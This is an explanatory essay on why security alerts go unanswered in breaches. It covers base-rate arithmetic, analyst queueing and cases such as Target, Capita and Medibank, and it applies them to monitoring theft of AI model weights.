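# Alert fatigue and ignored alarms in security breaches, and what they mean for monitoring at AI developers

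## What a security alert is and where the response can fail

Organisations run software that watches their computers and networks for signs of a break-in. When activity matches a rule or looks unusual, the software sends a message, called an alert, to the people responsible for security. Some break-ins succeed even though the victim's tools sent alerts about them. People often blame alert fatigue, meaning that staff had received so many alerts, most of them false alarms, that they no longer paid much attention. This explanation is sometimes right, but people also give it for failures that had little to do with attention, such as a broken sensor, which a remedy for inattentive staff would not fix. The distinction matters to AI developers because they have to decide how to monitor the files that hold their trained models.

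### One alert from start to finish

In November 2021 an intruder broke into a server at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research facility at the University of Illinois. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, reconstructs the attack from an incident report and the alert logs of the facility's security operations centre (SOC), the team that receives, investigates and responds to security alerts.

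At 03:42 the intruder connected to the server through a database program in which one username had no password, and two minutes later downloaded three files, at least one of them malicious. None of this raised an alert. Then the server began to contact other machines, 250 of them within five seconds. Each attempted connection was an event. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an event as any observable occurrence involving computing assets. The sensor, the tool that records events, was a network-monitoring program called Zeek. The burst of connections matched one of the SOC's detection rules, and the first alert went out at 03:44.

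The alert joined a queue. SOCs usually gather alerts and logs from many tools into one system, called a SIEM (security information and event management), and analysts work from its screen. Over the next three and a half hours the server set off about 1,100 alerts, nearly all of them about attempts to log in to outside machines. At 07:11 an analyst recognised the incident during triage, the first look at an alert, which decides whether staff dismiss it, investigate it or pass it on. The analyst immediately blocked all traffic to and from the server, about an hour before anyone confirmed that one of the downloaded files was malicious. Blocking the traffic was a form of containment, which means action that stops an attack from going further.

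In Illinois, the person who understood the alerts could also cut off the server. Elsewhere, an analyst may first have to escalate the alert, which means passing it to someone with more knowledge or authority. Nelson and colleagues use "escalation" only for adding resources or time, and "elevation" for bringing in higher management. The broader sense of escalation is more useful for tracing where an alert stopped being passed on.

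This response went well by the usual standards, but it still took three hours and 27 minutes from the first alert about the break-in. Yang and colleagues found that the same intruder had scanned at least 175 of the facility's machines about a month earlier, on five different days, and set off five alerts that drew no particular attention. These alerts were recognizable as warnings only in hindsight, because the scans looked much like the others that an open research network receives from all over the world.

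### Five points of failure

An attack can get past a monitoring system at any of five points along this path:

1. The sensor cannot see the attack.
2. The rule that would match it is missing, or someone has suppressed it.
3. Nobody reads the alert in time.
4. Someone reads the alert and misjudges it.
5. Someone judges the alert correctly, but nobody with authority acts.

If a sensor cannot see an attack, or no rule exists to detect it, there is no alert, so more diligence in the SOC would not help.

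Sensors often miss attacks even when the equipment works. The Illinois tools missed the break-in and caught only the noisy scanning that followed, so a quieter intruder might have gone unnoticed for a long time. Of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues could compare with the alert logs, four could not have been detected by network alerts. Network sensors also cannot read encrypted traffic unless the organisation decrypts it at a checkpoint, a practice called traffic inspection. The checkpoint can stop working too, as it did at the credit bureau Equifax when a certificate expired. Nelson and colleagues recommend that organisations also monitor their protection tools for signs of tampering, failure or compromise.

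A working sensor still needs a rule to decide what raises an alert, and narrowing that rule to reduce false alerts can make it miss attacks. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) describes a rule that looked for malware by its user agent, the label with which a program identifies itself to a web server. A harmless program used the same label, so the rule produced an alert for every web request the program made. The paper suggests adding an exception for the harmless program, excluding traffic to certain trusted addresses, or limiting the rule to one alert per machine in a given period. The first two are suppression rules, exceptions that stop a detection rule from raising alerts for chosen cases. Both are sensible, but they leave gaps for an intruder who imitates the exempt program or uses an exempt address. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that such exceptions accumulate and persist in collections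 of detection rules, which is worrying if an exception outlasts the reason for it.

The time at which an alert goes out matters. Yang and colleagues plotted the time of day at which the Illinois SOC discovered 91 attacks over two decades. Discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 a.m., although more attacks began outside working hours than within them. Discoveries were most common on Mondays and least common on Sundays. The SOC operates around the clock but has fewer staff at night and on weekends, which seems the most likely reason for the pattern.

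Misjudgement often comes from missing context. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed 21 practitioners from seven SOCs. One recalled a large volume of outgoing connections from a customer's network to another company. The team spent time investigating a possible attack before it learned that the customer had recently bought that company. After seeing many strange flows turn out to have a business explanation, an analyst could also make the opposite mistake and assume one for a flow that has none. Another interviewee explained that when an alert's description is vague, analysts are unsure whether there is an attack and take no action.

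An analyst who judges an alert correctly may still lack the authority to act on it. Many companies hire an outside firm to watch their networks, and an analyst at one such firm told Alahmadi and colleagues, "We don't have the authority to shut down communications". The firm notifies the customer, who decides. Even in-house, only senior management may have the power to shut down a critical service. Nelson and colleagues recommend that an organisation's incident policy specify which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment. They also suggest letting software perform some containment automatically, which removes the wait. Alahmadi and colleagues observe that most SOCs avoid automatic action that could disrupt the business, because frequent false alarms have made them distrust their tools. False alarms can therefore slow containment even when analysts are not fatigued.

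When an alarm goes unanswered, it can be hard for outsiders to tell afterwards whether the staff wrongly thought it was false or believed it but lacked the authority to act. Staff at the retailer Target, for example, received alarms in 2013 and took no action.

### False positives, benign triggers and precision

A false positive is an alert raised when no attack is under way. Either the tool is wrong, or it correctly reports activity that turns out to be legitimate, which analysts call a benign trigger. One analyst whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed gave the example of a rule that finds outdated, vulnerable versions of Java, a common software platform. The rule is right every time, but many companies knowingly run old versions for business reasons, so it produces a large number of alerts that require no action.

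Some alerts are hard to classify under these definitions. The same analyst described a customer that sells a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also the database command for deleting a table of data, so every sale set off an alert for an attempted attack on the database. Alahmadi and colleagues mention this case while discussing benign triggers, but it fits better as a plain error because the alert reported an attack when there was only a sale. Under either label, the customer could not switch off the rule without losing alerts for real attacks.

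The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An engineer can rewrite a badly written rule. Making the tool more accurate won't remove a benign trigger, because the tool is already accurate. Removing one takes knowledge of what the organisation considers normal, or an exception. Yang and colleagues put malicious activity that failed in a separate category, attack attempts. These are not false positives, since somebody really was attacking, but most of them need no human response and they add to the same queue.

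A security tool's false-positive rate is easy to confuse with its precision. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that raise an alert, while precision is the share of alerts that point to a real attack. Suppose a tool examines 100,000 harmless events in a day and raises an alert on 100 of them. Its false-positive rate is only 0.1%. If it also catches the day's one real attack, analysts receive 101 alerts of which one matters, so its precision is about 1%. Engineers who build the tool naturally measure its false-positive rate, but precision is closer to what analysts experience. The two measures are linked by the base rate, which is how common attacks are among all the events examined. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) points out that because attacks are rare, even a small false-positive rate produces a great many false alerts on a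 large network.

Published figures do not always distinguish precision from the false-positive rate. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that 99% of the alarms at his or her SOC were false positives. That means a precision of 1%, but the false-positive rate cannot be calculated from it. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) defines the false-positive rate differently, as the share of harmless alerts that an analyst labels malicious. This measures the analyst's mistakes and leaves out harmless events that never raised an alert. Comparing such percentages therefore requires checking the denominator of each.

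### What counts as alert fatigue

Alert fatigue, in the narrow sense, is a decline in people's attention or response to alerts, caused by the number of alerts or the share that are false. The term does not cover alerts that people neglect for other reasons.

Other definitions are broader. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) describes a mixture of many alerts, frequent false alarms and time pressure that wears down analysts' attention and the consistency of their decisions. Ndichu and colleagues say alert fatigue arises when any one of three quantities passes a limit set by the site: the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, their version of the false-positive rate, or the fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift. The first can pass its limit because two analysts are ill, so a SOC can have alert fatigue by this definition even when nobody's attention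 has declined. The definition is a poor tool for finding out why a particular alarm went unanswered, because alert fatigue would then be present in almost every breach at a busy organisation, though it may do no harm in their survey of software for shortening queues.

An invented case makes the point. At two o'clock on a Saturday morning an intruder starts copying customer records from a company's storage server to an outside address. On Monday the records are gone and nobody has done anything. Here are some of the things that might have happened:

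- The sensor had stopped recording on Thursday, when its disk filled up.
- The only analyst on duty was dealing with an unrelated emergency and never reached the alert.
- The analyst opened the alert, which read "Anomalous flow, policy 4417", could not tell what it meant and closed it.
- The analyst understood the alert and telephoned the one manager who could approve disconnecting the server. The manager was asleep.
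- The same rule had gone off 300 times that month, always because of a backup. The analyst used to check the destination address each time, had given up doing so, and closed this alert like the others.

Only the last of these failures is alert fatigue. Nearly all of them could appear under the same newspaper headline, but a detection tool that raised fewer alerts would not have helped with the full disk or the sleeping manager.

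Real cases are harder to classify, for two reasons. First, understaffing and fatigue overlap, since halving the number of alerts and doubling the number of analysts relieve the same queue. The test is whether the analyst would have handled this alert differently had the earlier ones been fewer or more often true, which requires evidence of how the analyst treated those earlier alerts. Second, fatigue can act well before the attack. Ndichu and colleagues list blanket suppression rules among the ways analysts cope with too many alerts. If a tired team switches off a rule in March and an intruder gets in through the gap in June, no one ignores an alarm in June, but the excess of alerts is still part of the cause. Such a case belongs with suppressed rules, with a note about why the team switched the rule off.

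### Egress monitoring and model weights

Egress monitoring means watching the data that leaves a network for signs of theft. AI developers have an unusually strong reason to want it, because their most valuable property includes model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it and without the developer's supervision. Weights also suit egress monitoring better than most secrets do, because they are so large. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, and a thief who wants them over the network has to move that much data past the sensor, unless the thief can compress it. RAND, an American research organisation, notes that research insights, by contrast, can leak through conversations or a visible screen, which carry very little data. But legitimate work also moves large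 amounts of data. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) includes nightly backups, with their large reads and spikes of replication traffic, among the legitimate activities that resemble an attack. An alert about a backup would be a benign trigger of the kind that teaches analysts to ignore alerts.

Responders also have little time, because disconnecting a machine after the copy has finished does not recover the data. Two terabytes take nearly four and a half hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the alert came when the copying began, a response as fast as the one in Illinois would interrupt the theft about three-quarters of the way through. At ten gigabits per second, the copy takes 27 minutes, and the same response would come three hours too late.

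## Why most alerts about rare attacks are false

The more false alerts there are in a queue, the longer an alert about a theft in progress may wait before anyone reads it. When attacks are rare, false alerts can outnumber true ones even if the detection tool makes few mistakes.

### From the base rate to precision

A tool's precision depends on three quantities: the base rate *b* (the share of events that belong to attacks), the detection rate *d* (the share of attack events that raise an alert) and the false-positive rate *f*. True alerts make up a share *b* × *d* of all events, and false alerts make up a share (1 − *b*) × *f*. Precision is true alerts divided by all alerts:

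precision = (*b* × *d*) ÷ (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

This is a form of Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. In 2000 the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied it to a hypothetical site with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users, which together produce a million log records a day. Axelsson assumed two attempted intrusions a day and estimated from an earlier study of system logs that each would affect ten records. That makes 20 attack records in a million, a base rate of 0.002%.

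Suppose the tool raises an alert for each of the 20 attack records. If its false-positive rate is 1 in 1,000, it also raises about 1,000 alerts for the 999,980 harmless records. Only 20 of the day's roughly 1,020 alerts are true, a precision of about 2%.

| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Precision with perfect detection | Precision with 70% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1,000 | 2% | 1.4% |
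| 1 in 10,000 | about 100 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 10 | 67% | 58% |

Better detection barely changes the share of alerts that are true, while each tenfold cut in the false-positive rate changes it a great deal. For half the alerts to be true, the false-positive rate must be about as low as the base rate multiplied by the detection rate. A false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, which would be excellent in most fields, is fifty times too high here.

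Axelsson's own daily counts are ten times smaller because he grouped the records into 100,000 events of ten records each. This gives one false alarm a day at a rate of 1 in 100,000 and 100 a day at 1 in 1,000, but the percentages are the same. He thought that a security officer who received 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones would stop caring about any of them, even with enough time to check them all. Arithmetic cannot establish how people would react, and nobody had run experiments on this in computer security, so Axelsson relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills.

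Axelsson also compared published test results with his requirement of 70% detection at 1 false alarm in 100,000 events. The anomaly detectors, which flag unusual behaviour, had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. Some tools that look for known attack patterns came close to meeting it. Those results are old, but better tools would not lower the requirement, because it comes from the base rate. He expected the base rate to fall, since faster computers would write more records without a matching rise in attacks.

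### What a look is worth

An alert that has a 98% chance of being false is still very informative, because it raises the chance that a given record belongs to an attack from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 51.

An alert is worth checking if the expected loss averted exceeds the cost of checking. Suppose an alert has a 0.01% chance of pointing to a theft that would cost £100 million, and that checking it would certainly stop the theft. The expected loss averted is £10,000. If an analyst costs £40 an hour, a 15-minute check costs £10, which would break even if the chance of a real theft were one in ten million. If the analyst had only a 50% chance of recognising the theft in time, the expected loss averted would still be £5,000.

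Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, put the same comparison into a decision tree. They assumed for illustration that failing to respond to an intrusion costs 500 times as much as responding to a false alarm. Responding is then worthwhile if at least one alert in about 500 is real. They applied this to a 1998 test with 43 attempted intrusions among 660,000 network sessions. One of their example detectors, at its best setting, caught 72% of intrusions and raised false alarms on 0.015% of sessions, which is about 31 true alerts and 99 false ones. Three-quarters of the alerts were false, but responding to every alert still had the lowest expected cost. Missed intrusions accounted for about 98% of that cost.

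Whether an alert is worth escalating depends on the cost ratio. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* uses a ratio of ten, which puts the threshold for escalation at about 9%. Axelsson's 2% alerts would fall below it. The decision also depends heavily on the response. Disconnecting a busy server can cost far more than the £10 for a look, so the same alert can justify a look but not disconnection.

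The £10,000 figure must be too high for most alerts. A SOC that received 100 alerts a day, each with a 0.01% chance of a £100 million loss, would expect one such loss every 100 days. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement at one SOC in which about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks, but few attacks threaten a loss close to £100 million. If the expected loss from a typical alert is a thousandth of the £10,000 figure, a check that costs £10 only just breaks even. Low precision alone is still a poor reason to dismiss alerts about an organisation's most valuable property, though a shortage of time forces staff to dismiss them.

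### When alerts arrive faster than anyone can read them

Some alerts take analysts longer to review than others. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* uses a single rate of 12 alerts an hour, or five minutes each, while *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) varies the time with the alert's severity. At an assumed average of 15 minutes, one analyst can handle four alerts an hour.

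In the simplest model of a queue, if the analyst is busy for a share *u* of the time, an alert waits an average of 15 minutes × *u* ÷ (1 − *u*) before the analyst opens it.

| Alerts an hour | Share of time the analyst is busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 15 minutes |
| 3.2 | 80% | 60 minutes |
| 3.8 | 95% | 285 minutes |
| 4 or more | 100% | no limit: the backlog keeps growing |

If alerts increase from 3.2 an hour to 3.8, less than a fifth, they wait nearly five times as long. This is because alerts arrive unevenly and an analyst can clear a backlog only during quiet spells, which a very busy analyst almost never has. At five alerts an hour, one more than the analyst can handle, the backlog grows by 24 alerts a day.

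When an analyst is busy 80% of the time, about 36% of alerts wait more than an hour. At 95%, about 78% do. Capita, a British outsourcing company that suffered a breach in 2023, had a response target of one hour. An analyst who looks fully employed but not overwhelmed would miss such a target for most alerts.

The model assumes that:

- alerts arrive independently of each other at a steady average rate;
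- looks take 15 minutes on average but vary a lot, with many short ones and a few long ones;
- one analyst works without breaks and takes alerts in order of arrival;
- nobody abandons an alert, and the queue has run long enough to settle down.

If every check took exactly 15 minutes, the waits would halve. Sharing a queue among several analysts shortens them more. With five analysts who are each busy 80% of the time, an alert would wait about eight minutes on average, and at 95% it would wait about 53 minutes. The single-analyst figures therefore overstate the waits for a large team on a weekday, though they may be about right for a night shift.

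More realistic models drop some of these assumptions. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of payment fraud, includes a team of analysts who work in shifts, and it counts an alert as expired if nobody resolves it while the payment can still be stopped. Expiry matters for data theft too. An alert that waits an hour is of little use if the attacker copied the data in 27 minutes.

*Two Can Play That Game* (2018) describes security centres whose analysts spend 80% of their effort on alerts and the rest on reports, training and writing detection rules. To leave some slack, managers set the expected flow of alerts just below what the analysts can clear with that 80%. In a surge, analysts spend the other 20% on alerts too, which raises their capacity by a quarter, and managers and on-call staff can also help. This works for a short emergency, but if the surge becomes permanent, nobody has time to improve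 the rules that produce the false alerts.

When there are more alerts than an analyst has time to read, opening one means leaving another unopened. The analyst can then reasonably skip an alert with a 2% chance of being true if another with similar stakes has a 20% chance. But the employer sets the limit on the analyst's time, and should hire more analysts if the unread alerts are worth far more than £10 each.

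### Where the simple calculation misleads

The result of the calculation can change enormously depending on what counts as an event. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux* counts every packet, the small unit in which networks carry data. In its example, a network receives 2.5 terabytes a day, or about 120 million packets an hour, and the tool has a false-positive rate of 0.37%. That produces about 443,000 false alerts an hour. If each analyst handled 12 alerts an hour, a shift would need about 37,000 analysts. No organisation would run a tool that way. Most would count connections, which contain many packets, and would combine repeated alerts. A false-positive rate therefore means little without its unit, because two tools with the same percentage can produce very different workloads. Axelsson admitted that he had "somewhat skirted the issue" by fixing his unit at ten records.

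Alerts are also not independent. A thousand false alerts may have only three causes, such as a nightly backup, a badly written rule and a misconfigured printer, and an analyst who identifies all three has dealt with the whole thousand. If someone groups the alerts by cause, precision calculated per alert therefore overstates the work of investigating them.

Clusters of alerts make the queue worse unless they are grouped. Gurjar and Camp (2026), in *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series*, analysed 251 million alerts from 120 sensors at an American public university. Alerts rated critical arrived at an average of 5.64 a minute. The standard deviation, which measures how much the count varies from minute to minute, was 14.26. It would have been about 2.4 if the alerts had arrived independently at a steady rate. The busiest minute had 1,225 critical alerts. At 15 minutes each,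 that minute would have produced 306 hours of work. Even the average flow would have kept about 85 analysts permanently busy, so nobody could have examined these alerts one at a time.

Dependence between tools also limits the benefit of adding a second one. Ulvila and Gaffney multiply the false-positive rates of two independent tools to get the rate when staff respond only if both raise an alert. If each tool's rate is 1 in 1,000, the combined rate is one in a million, and precision in Axelsson's example would rise from 2% to about 95%. But a large backup could easily set off both tools, and then the second adds little. Requiring both alerts also misses more attacks, because if each tool independently detects 70% of attacks, only 49% set off both.

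However, an attack that raises many alerts is easier to catch than the precision alone would suggest, because the analyst needs to recognise it only once. Each of Axelsson's intrusions leaves ten records. A tool that caught only 20% of attack records, each independently, would still raise at least one alert for 89% of intrusions. If the tool catches all ten records and an analyst has time to open a random tenth of the day's 1,020 alerts, the chance of opening at least one alert from a given intrusion is about 65%, although only 2% of the alerts are true. The break-in at Illinois set off about 1,100 alerts, so an analyst who opened one in a hundred would almost certainly have seen it.

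This advantage depends on the attack setting off many alerts and on the analyst recognising what they show. If ten alerts have the same vague description, the analyst may misread all of them in the same way. A thief who copies one large file over one connection may set off only one alert.

### Formal measures of fatigue

Alert fatigue is a change in how analysts respond to alerts, whereas precision and waiting times describe the load on them. The three measures that Ndichu and colleagues propose capture this change poorly. For example, their false-positive rate counts harmless alerts that an analyst labels malicious, so it would fall to zero if a worn-out analyst dismissed every alert.

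The uninvestigated rate, the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, mostly measures capacity. If five alerts arrive every hour and a fully attentive analyst handles four, 20% go uninvestigated. The rate could also rise because tired analysts work more slowly, so a high rate does not show whether a SOC has too many alerts for its analysts or analysts who are fatigued.

The fall in an analyst's accuracy over a shift comes closest to fatigue in the narrow sense, but accuracy is a bad way to measure it when attacks are rare. Suppose an analyst reviews Axelsson's 1,020 alerts, recognises all 20 true ones and wrongly labels 50 of the 1,000 false ones as malicious. That is an accuracy of about 95%. An analyst who has given up and dismisses every alert is right about all 1,000 false ones and scores 98%, so giving up looks like an improvement. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux* rejects accuracy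 as a measure of detection tools for much the same reason, because harmless events vastly outnumber attacks and dominate the score.

A better measure would be the share of true alerts that the analyst recognises early and late in a shift. Real attacks are too rare to give a reliable figure, so the SOC would have to plant realistic test alerts. It would also need to repeat the test over months, because an analyst who learned long ago to ignore alerts from a certain rule will ignore them throughout the shift, and a comparison within one shift would show no decline.

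## Investigations of breaches in which alarms sounded

Most public knowledge of unanswered alarms comes from journalists, legislative staff, regulators and consultants who reconstructed a breach afterwards. They can often establish that an alert went out and how long it went unanswered. But they seldom know how the same staff had treated earlier alerts of the same kind, which they would need to know to show that fatigue was the reason.

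### Target, 2013

Target, an American retail chain, had prepared for the kind of attack it suffered. *Missed Alarms and 40 Million Stolen Credit Card Numbers* (Riley, Elgin and colleagues, 2014), a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation, reported that the company had begun installing a $1.6 million malware detection tool from the security firm FireEye six months before the breach. A team in Bangalore watched Target's computers around the clock and reported anything suspicious to the company's security operations center in Minneapolis.

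*A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), compiled by the Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff, gives a detailed timeline. The intruders entered Target's network on 12 November 2013, reportedly with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor. Over the next two and a half weeks, they put a program on Target's tills that copied card numbers from their memory. On Saturday 30 November, they installed three versions of a second program on a Target server to get the numbers out, and they updated it twice more around midnight between 2 and 3 December.

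FireEye's tool raised an alert each time the attackers installed malware. Target's Symantec antivirus software had already detected malicious behaviour on the same server around 28 November. According to Riley and colleagues, the Bangalore team received an alert on 30 November and flagged it to Minneapolis, but nothing happened.

The intruders began moving the stolen data out of Target's network on 2 December. Over two weeks they took 11 gigabytes, always between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m., presumably so that the transfers would blend in with the traffic of a busy shopping day. Target learned of the breach on 12 December, twelve days after the first FireEye alert, when the US Justice Department told it about suspicious activity on cards used in its stores. The intruders got about 40 million card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million customers.

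The alerts of 30 November gave Target about two days to prevent the theft entirely. The alerts of 2 December may have come too late for that. A Bloomberg passage quoted in Schneier (2014), *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach*, places them before the first transfer, but the Senate staff date the first transfer to 2 December and the update of the program to just before midnight that day. If the transfers happened only during shopping hours, the alert about the update came some hours after the first data had left. Acting on it could still have stopped most of the two weeks of transfers.

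All this depended on someone in Minneapolis taking the alerts seriously. They carried the generic name "malware.binary", which indicated that the tool had found a malicious program but not which program or what it did. Analysts still had other information to follow up. *Target Ignored Signs of Data Breach*, a post by the user puddingebola on the technology forum Slashdot, quoted a press report that counted up to five such alarms, all at the top of FireEye's severity scale. The tool had also identified the addresses of the servers to which the thieves planned to send the data, and the Star Tribune, Target's local newspaper, noted that both security teams had received these addresses.

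FireEye's tool could also delete malware automatically, but Target's security team had switched this function off. *Target ignored its own warning system* (Dissent, 2014) quotes a Reuters report in which two security experts said that the vast majority of FireEye's customers did the same. The function was known for deleting harmless data, which could stop a company's email and web traffic. Alahmadi and colleagues later heard about the same distrust of automatic action in their interviews. False alarms had therefore contributed to the breach before any analyst looked at an alert, because they had led customers to rely on a person to respond to detections.

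Target at first declined to comment on the details. After the article appeared, a spokeswoman said that the team had seen a small amount of the intruders' activity. In her fuller statement, printed in Dark Reading's *Target Ignored Data Breach Alarms*, she said that the activity was "evaluated and acted upon", but that the team had decided it "did not warrant immediate follow up". Whatever action the team took did not stop the theft.

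In *Written Testimony* to Congress two weeks later, Target's chief financial officer, Mulligan (2014), stated that Target logged more than a billion activities on an average day, that software narrowed these to a few hundred events for the SOC, and that analysts opened dozens of cases a day for further assessment. If "a few hundred" means 300 and each event takes 15 minutes, the work takes 75 hours a day, or between nine and ten analysts on eight-hour shifts. A company of Target's size could afford that, though Mulligan did not say how many analysts it had.

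By Target's own account, its failure came at the fourth of the five points, when someone read the alert and misjudged it. Target had a reason to prefer "evaluated" to "ignored", but the admission was still awkward for the company, and Mulligan repeated it before the Senate. The Bangalore team seems to have judged the alert correctly, or at least thought it worth passing on, so the mistake was probably made in Minneapolis.

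It is unknown whether alert fatigue caused the mistake. The Senate staff wrote only that Target's analysts could possibly have taken the alert for a false positive "if the system was frequently alarming", and they did not establish that it was, though people often cite their report as evidence of alert fatigue. The staff worked from published accounts rather than Target's records, and they took the FireEye alerts from the Bloomberg article, which relied mostly on unnamed sources. Their report is therefore not independent evidence about the alerts. Neither document gives the number of earlier "malware.binary" alerts at Target or the share of them that were false.

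### Neiman Marcus, 2013

Thieves also stole card data from Neiman Marcus, a chain of luxury department stores, in 2013. Dissent wrote, in a single sentence, that they set off almost 60,000 alarms, compared with Target's five, and that staff ignored them as false positives. A company spokeswoman told Bloomberg Businessweek that the 60,000 entries were spread over three and a half months and made up about 1% or less of the entries in the logs. At 1%, staff would have faced roughly 57,000 entries a day, about 570 of them from the intrusion.

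Staff may also have made far fewer than 60,000 mistakes, since one wrong conclusion about a program would lead them to dismiss every later alarm about it. The case fits the fourth point, misjudgement, if Dissent is right about what staff believed. It would fit the third if most of the entries were in a log that nobody read. Of the cases here, this one is closest to the popular picture of alert fatigue, but it has the weakest evidence.

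### Capita, 2023

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the United Kingdom, had much better evidence about Capita than the Senate staff had about Target. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) draws on Capita's written answers, a forensic report by Microsoft and the SOC's own performance figures.

| Date and time (2023) | Event | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
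| 22 March, 07:52 | A malicious file downloads onto an employee's laptop | |
| 22 March, 08:00 | Capita's detection tool raises a high-priority alert | 0 |
| 22 March, about 08:50 | The SOC receives a second message, that the first alert has missed its response target | 50 minutes |
| 22 March, 12:21 | The intruder logs in with an administrator account that controls much of the network | 4 hours |
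| 23 March, 13:06 | The tool detects malware collecting passwords from the laptop's browsers | 29 hours |
| 24 March, 18:07 | The SOC cuts the laptop off from the network | 58 hours |
| 29 March, 09:22 | Capita declares a major incident | 7 days |
| 29 March, 17:26 | Data begins to leave | 7 days |
| 31 March, 00:22 | The intruder begins to deploy ransomware, which encrypts files so that the victim cannot use them | 9 days |

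The intruder took about 975 gigabytes, including personal records of some 6.7 million people.

The alert was clearly worded, in plain English, and contained the phrases "Threat Alert – High", "Credential Access" and "Privilege Escalation". It identified the laptop and pointed the analyst to a written procedure. The ICO thought that the tool should have raised the alert from the second-highest priority to the highest once it detected the malware. This might have helped, but Capita's SOC had no highest-priority alerts open at the time that would have come before this one.

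The SOC often had only one analyst per shift. Capita then had about 43,000 employees, and the ICO considered three analysts per shift typical for an organisation of that size. It cited studies suggesting that a SOC with about 200 alerts a day needs three to five. At 15 minutes each, 200 alerts take 50 hours, more than two analysts per shift could finish in a day. One analyst per shift could clear at most 96 a day. Capita's daily alert counts are redacted in the published notice, so readers cannot tell how far the work exceeded what one analyst could do.

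Capita's target was to respond to 95% of high-priority alerts within an hour. From November 2022 to March 2023, it managed between 19% and 29% each month. Its security operations centre never met its target for alerts of any priority in the six months before the attack or the six months after it. Senior managers knew that the centre was performing poorly. In January 2023, two months before the attack, Capita approved a case for investment that had been put forward the previous September.

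These figures also suggest why the second message at 08:50 had no effect. If the SOC received such a message whenever an alert was late, it received one for about three-quarters of its high-priority alerts. The messages would have been accurate, but a warning that comes with most high-priority alerts does little to help an analyst decide what to do first.

One of Capita's defences was that the SOC had been dealing with considerably more alerts than normal. In the first three weeks of March, high-priority alerts were indeed twice their average for the period, and total alerts were about 22% above theirs. But the SOC had performed worse in December and January, when it had fewer alerts, so the surge cannot explain a failure that had begun months earlier.

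Capita also argued that the one-hour target was an internal aspiration, deliberately stricter than what it promised clients. The ICO compared it with the published targets of 16 other security services, which ranged from 15 minutes to four hours for alerts of similar priority and averaged just over an hour. Capita's target was therefore typical, and its 58-hour response would have missed all 16 of the others.

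Capita's third defence is more relevant to where the response failed. Capita said it was factually inaccurate to claim that nothing happened for 58 hours. It said its detection tool had stopped the malicious process immediately, and that the SOC, which had no power to disconnect the laptop, had raised a ticket asking for the laptop to be removed. The ICO replied that Capita's earlier answers had not mentioned an automatic stop and that the incident log did not clearly show one. Even if the tool did stop the process, it did so too late, because the process had already downloaded two more pieces of malware. In its press statement, *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), the ICO does accept that there was "some immediate automated action".

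If the SOC did raise a ticket that morning, someone had read the alert and wanted the laptop removed. The failure then belongs at the fifth point, where the alert is judged correctly but nobody with the power to act does so. On the ICO's account it belongs at the third, because nobody dealt with the alert in time. The third fits the evidence better, since Capita gave its version late and that version conflicts with what it had said before. The delay is strange on either account. In the simple queue calculated earlier, an analyst who reaches a quarter of alerts within an hour would almost never leave one for 58 hours, so either staff did not take alerts in order of arrival or someone set this one aside.

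None of this is evidence of fatigue in the narrow sense. The ICO suspected inadequate staffing, insufficient training, inefficient processes or a mixture of these. An analyst working alone through months of backlog may well become less attentive, but the ICO published nothing about how analysts treated the alerts they did open.

The ICO concluded that a response within an hour, or even within four, would probably have confined the attack to one laptop. This is plausible, because the intruder needed more than four hours to obtain the administrator account. However, no tribunal tested the conclusion. Capita admitted liability and agreed not to appeal, and the final penalty was £14 million, down from the £45 million the ICO first proposed. The other half of the case against Capita was that it had not separated its most powerful accounts from the rest of the network, a weakness that testers had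 reported at least three times.

Capita's response also included a failure that fits none of the five points well. Before any data left, Capita had answered the alert but had contained only the laptop that the alert named. The SOC disconnected that laptop nearly five days before the first data left, when the intruder had already moved to other machines. The SOC's procedure told staff to find out how far an attack had spread, but the ICO could not establish whether they had checked. On 28 March Capita put the laptop back into service after an antivirus scan found nothing. It declared a major incident the next morning, eight hours before the first data left, and the intruder still took almost a terabyte.

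### Medibank and Ireland's health service

Court papers describe a similar case at Medibank, an Australian health insurer, though they contain one side's allegations rather than a court's findings. Australia's privacy regulator sued the company in 2024 over the breach, alleging that Medibank's detection software raised alerts about the intruder around 24 August 2022 and sent them to an email address the security team used. According to the regulator, neither Medibank nor the outside firm supporting it triaged or escalated the alerts appropriately, and the intruder went on to take about 520 gigabytes over the following seven weeks.

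The case is hard to classify because the word "appropriately" could cover either an email that nobody opened or one that someone opened and dismissed. For now, it seems more likely that nobody opened the email, because alerts sent to a shared mailbox can easily go unread.

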